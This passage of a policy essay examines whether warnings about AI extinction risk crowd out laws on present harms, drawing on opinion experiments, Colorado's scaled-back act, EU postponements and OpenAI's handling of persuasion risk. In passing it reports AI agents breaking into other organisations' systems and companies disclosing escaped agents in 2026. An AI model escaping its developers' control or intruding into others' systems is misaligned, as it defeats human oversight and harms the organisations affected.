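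The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The only sign of displacement is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance after the correction. That fall is less than 5% of the scale's range, and the larger experiment in June, designed partly to replicate the earlier two, found no such fall. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Every group in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

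This is good evidence against displacement in people's opinions, at least over a few minutes. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of news coverage do. The experiments also took place two years before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. And participants didn't have to choose between dangers, because they could give two of them nine points each. A committee that holds a hearing on one danger has to postpone the other.

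In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the same experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, interprets the result better. It counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

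Research on campaigning gives another reason to doubt that extinction crowds out the public's other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. In their message tests, concern rose when the subject was closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If messages about extinction don't hold the public's attention for long, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from present harms. Legislators and donors, who control the money and the agenda, may respond differently.

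### What happened to laws on present harms

Of the almost 150 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, at most two were frontier laws, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. California and New York, which passed those two, also passed laws on companion chatbots the same year. This doesn't rule out displacement, because an active legislature may pass more laws of every kind and might have passed even more without the frontier bill. Counting laws also doesn't measure how strong they are.

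| Rule | Present harm | What legislators did | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | passed it in 2025 | May 2026 for websites, which must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| New York's companion chatbot law | chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users | passed it in 2025 | November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | the same | passed it in 2025 | January 2026 |
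| Colorado's law on automated decisions | unfair decisions about jobs, housing, loans and services | narrowed it in May 2026 | January 2027 instead of June 2026 |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | errors and bias in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | postponed them in July 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" | fake sexual images of real people; child abuse material | added it in July 2026 | December 2026 |

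#### Colorado

Colorado made the clearest retreat. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Companies that used such systems would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects every year. These duties never took effect. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops all three and relies mostly on disclosure.

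Under the new act, an employer that uses software to score job applicants must tell them beforehand. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. One gain is that the act covers employees and job applicants, whom the state's privacy law mostly leaves out.

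The public record points to several causes for this retreat, and fear of catastrophe isn't among them. Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to revisit the original act before he signed it. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, March 2026) reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to gut it. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act would make it redesign or retrain its Grok model to suit the state's views on fairness, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case, and an official quoted in CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* complained that such laws impose "woke DEI ideology" on AI products.

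A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI law on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). One sponsor said the bill protected consumers without being "onerous" for developers and businesses (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Colorado had no frontier AI law that could have taken up its legislators' time.

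#### The European Union

The EU's record looks more like displacement. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to delay the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so job applicants have to wait longer for protection. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on schedule, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

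The official explanation is that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Rules for general-purpose models depend much less on national authorities, because the European Commission supervises those models. A critic could reply that the standards were late because officials had put their best people on frontier models. That would be evidence of displacement, and staffing records could show whether it happened.

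The same amendment added some protection by banning AI systems made to produce child abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok and reports that the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

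#### Looking for the cause

The alarm of 2026 probably did not cause either retreat. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their escaped agents that summer, after Polis had signed Colorado's new act and EU negotiators had reached their provisional deal of 7 May. Earlier warnings, such as the extinction statement of 2023, could still have had some influence.

A simpler explanation is that the rules differ in how many businesses they affect. Colorado's original act and the EU's high-risk rules would have applied to ordinary employers, banks, insurers and hospitals, all of which can complain to legislators. The frontier laws apply to a small number of developers. The laws on chatbots and fake intimate images affect more companies, but they deal with narrow harms whose victims are easy to identify, and legislators find it hard to vote against protecting those victims. A legislature that wanted to look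 active without burdening most employers would produce roughly this record even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

Narrow laws also meet resistance. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the Justice Department was backing xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images. Both had opposed Colorado's act four months earlier, so some opposition to laws on present harms comes from those who object to state AI laws generally.

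Displacement could still have played a part. It would probably hurt demanding laws most, since they need years of sustained attention, and those are the laws that legislators weakened or postponed. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar legislatures with and without a catastrophe bill, and count hearings and staff hours as well as laws. Only three states have frontier laws, which is too few for a convincing comparison.

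Congress could also cause displacement directly. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws. MacCleery complains that the framework has only limited language on deepfakes and scams and no privacy standard. If Congress attached a broad override to a law about catastrophe, state protections for job applicants would disappear. A frontier law that left other state laws alone would avoid this, so the override clause is the most important part for people worried about displacement.

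### Orphan risks

Displacement can also happen inside companies, where there is better evidence for it. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. An *orphan risk* is one that matters to society but that a company's formal safety process doesn't cover. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company keeps in a framework it writes for itself: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can audit the work, and how much of a competitive disadvantage managing the risk would create.

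OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the main example. In December 2023, the company's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, in a new version that covered only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, but these had no published thresholds or advance commitments.

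OpenAI restored persuasion to its list of risks in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation", when it published a framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The company admitted that its work on this risk was exploratory. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown, and concludes that the company changed its list because of the law. The EU's rules were probably the main reason, since SB 53 doesn't include manipulation among the behaviours it counts towards a catastrophe.

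OpenAI set a very high threshold for severity, and persuasion, a risk it had tracked for 16 months, fell below it. This is the best-documented case of a focus on catastrophe displacing attention to a lesser harm. OpenAI may have had other reasons for dropping persuasion, since it is also hard to measure and limiting it could make a product less attractive. The case also complicates the critics' argument, because duties on frontier models brought manipulation back into scope. The outcome depends on which harms a frontier law lists, and a legislature can include manipulation without removing the others.

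### Sincere warnings can still distract

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, published in autumn 2026, argues that the industry uses fantasies of technological dominance to hide its financial weaknesses and deflect demands for regulation. It also says that widespread panic about AI led to little legislation. But it attributes this to lawmakers' fear of falling behind China and a long-standing belief that new technology is good for society, neither of which is a fear of extinction. If that explanation is right, warnings of catastrophe also failed to produce laws to prevent it.

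*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the charge of bad faith by pointing out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Several employees have quit AI companies to warn about the danger, and one of them risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, years before he co-founded Anthropic and before he worked in the technology industry.

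Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to believe that companies invented the worry about catastrophe. It is less relevant to whether that worry displaces attention to present harms, which depends on its effects. A sincere warning can still fill the news on the day a hiring bill fails in committee. Companies can also believe a warning and support the version of a law that suits them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill shows why critics remain suspicious. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release above the same harm thresholds as California's SB 53. Zeteo treats this as permission for a model to kill or injure up to 50 people at a time, but other laws still apply to smaller harms. Those laws help only while they remain in force, which is another reason to watch for a clause that would override them.

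### The reverse worry

Attention to visible harms could also reduce preparation for rare ones. In August 2024 several members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In a letter quoted by The Nation (2024), they said the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. The Nation replied that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many aimed at those risks, and that leaving some risks out of one bill is no reason to oppose what it does cover.

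The state senator who wrote SB 1047, Scott Wiener, called the letter "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The magazine adds that the letter worked, whether or not it was written in bad faith. That claim is too strong, since Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and both camps should be held to the same standard of proof about causes. Still, the letter is a clear example of politicians using present harms to argue against a law on catastrophe. It is harder to find a clear example in the record of 2025 and 2026 of a politician opposing a chatbot or hiring bill because extinction matters more.

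Congress has done more about visible harms. It passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 but had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. This may only mean that a bill about fake intimate images is easier to write and to support. Public opinion also favors attention to immediate harms, since participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already thought them more likely. Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on the effect of headlines about existential risk, but one of their groups read only about immediate harms. Other researchers could use the published data to check whether reading about immediate harms made people care less about catastrophe.

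Money for preparation is also at risk. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, by more than 40%. A budget for standards and testing has few defenders when voters can't see what it prevents, though attention to chatbots didn't cause this proposal. The cut would weaken work on both present and future harms.

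The article also calls for emergency laws that legislators draft now and pass when a crisis begins. These would compete very little with bills on present harms, because a draft takes some staff time but needs no hearings or votes until legislators use it. But the legislature would have to pass the article's proposed shutdown power before the crisis, on the same crowded calendar as the chatbot and hiring bills.
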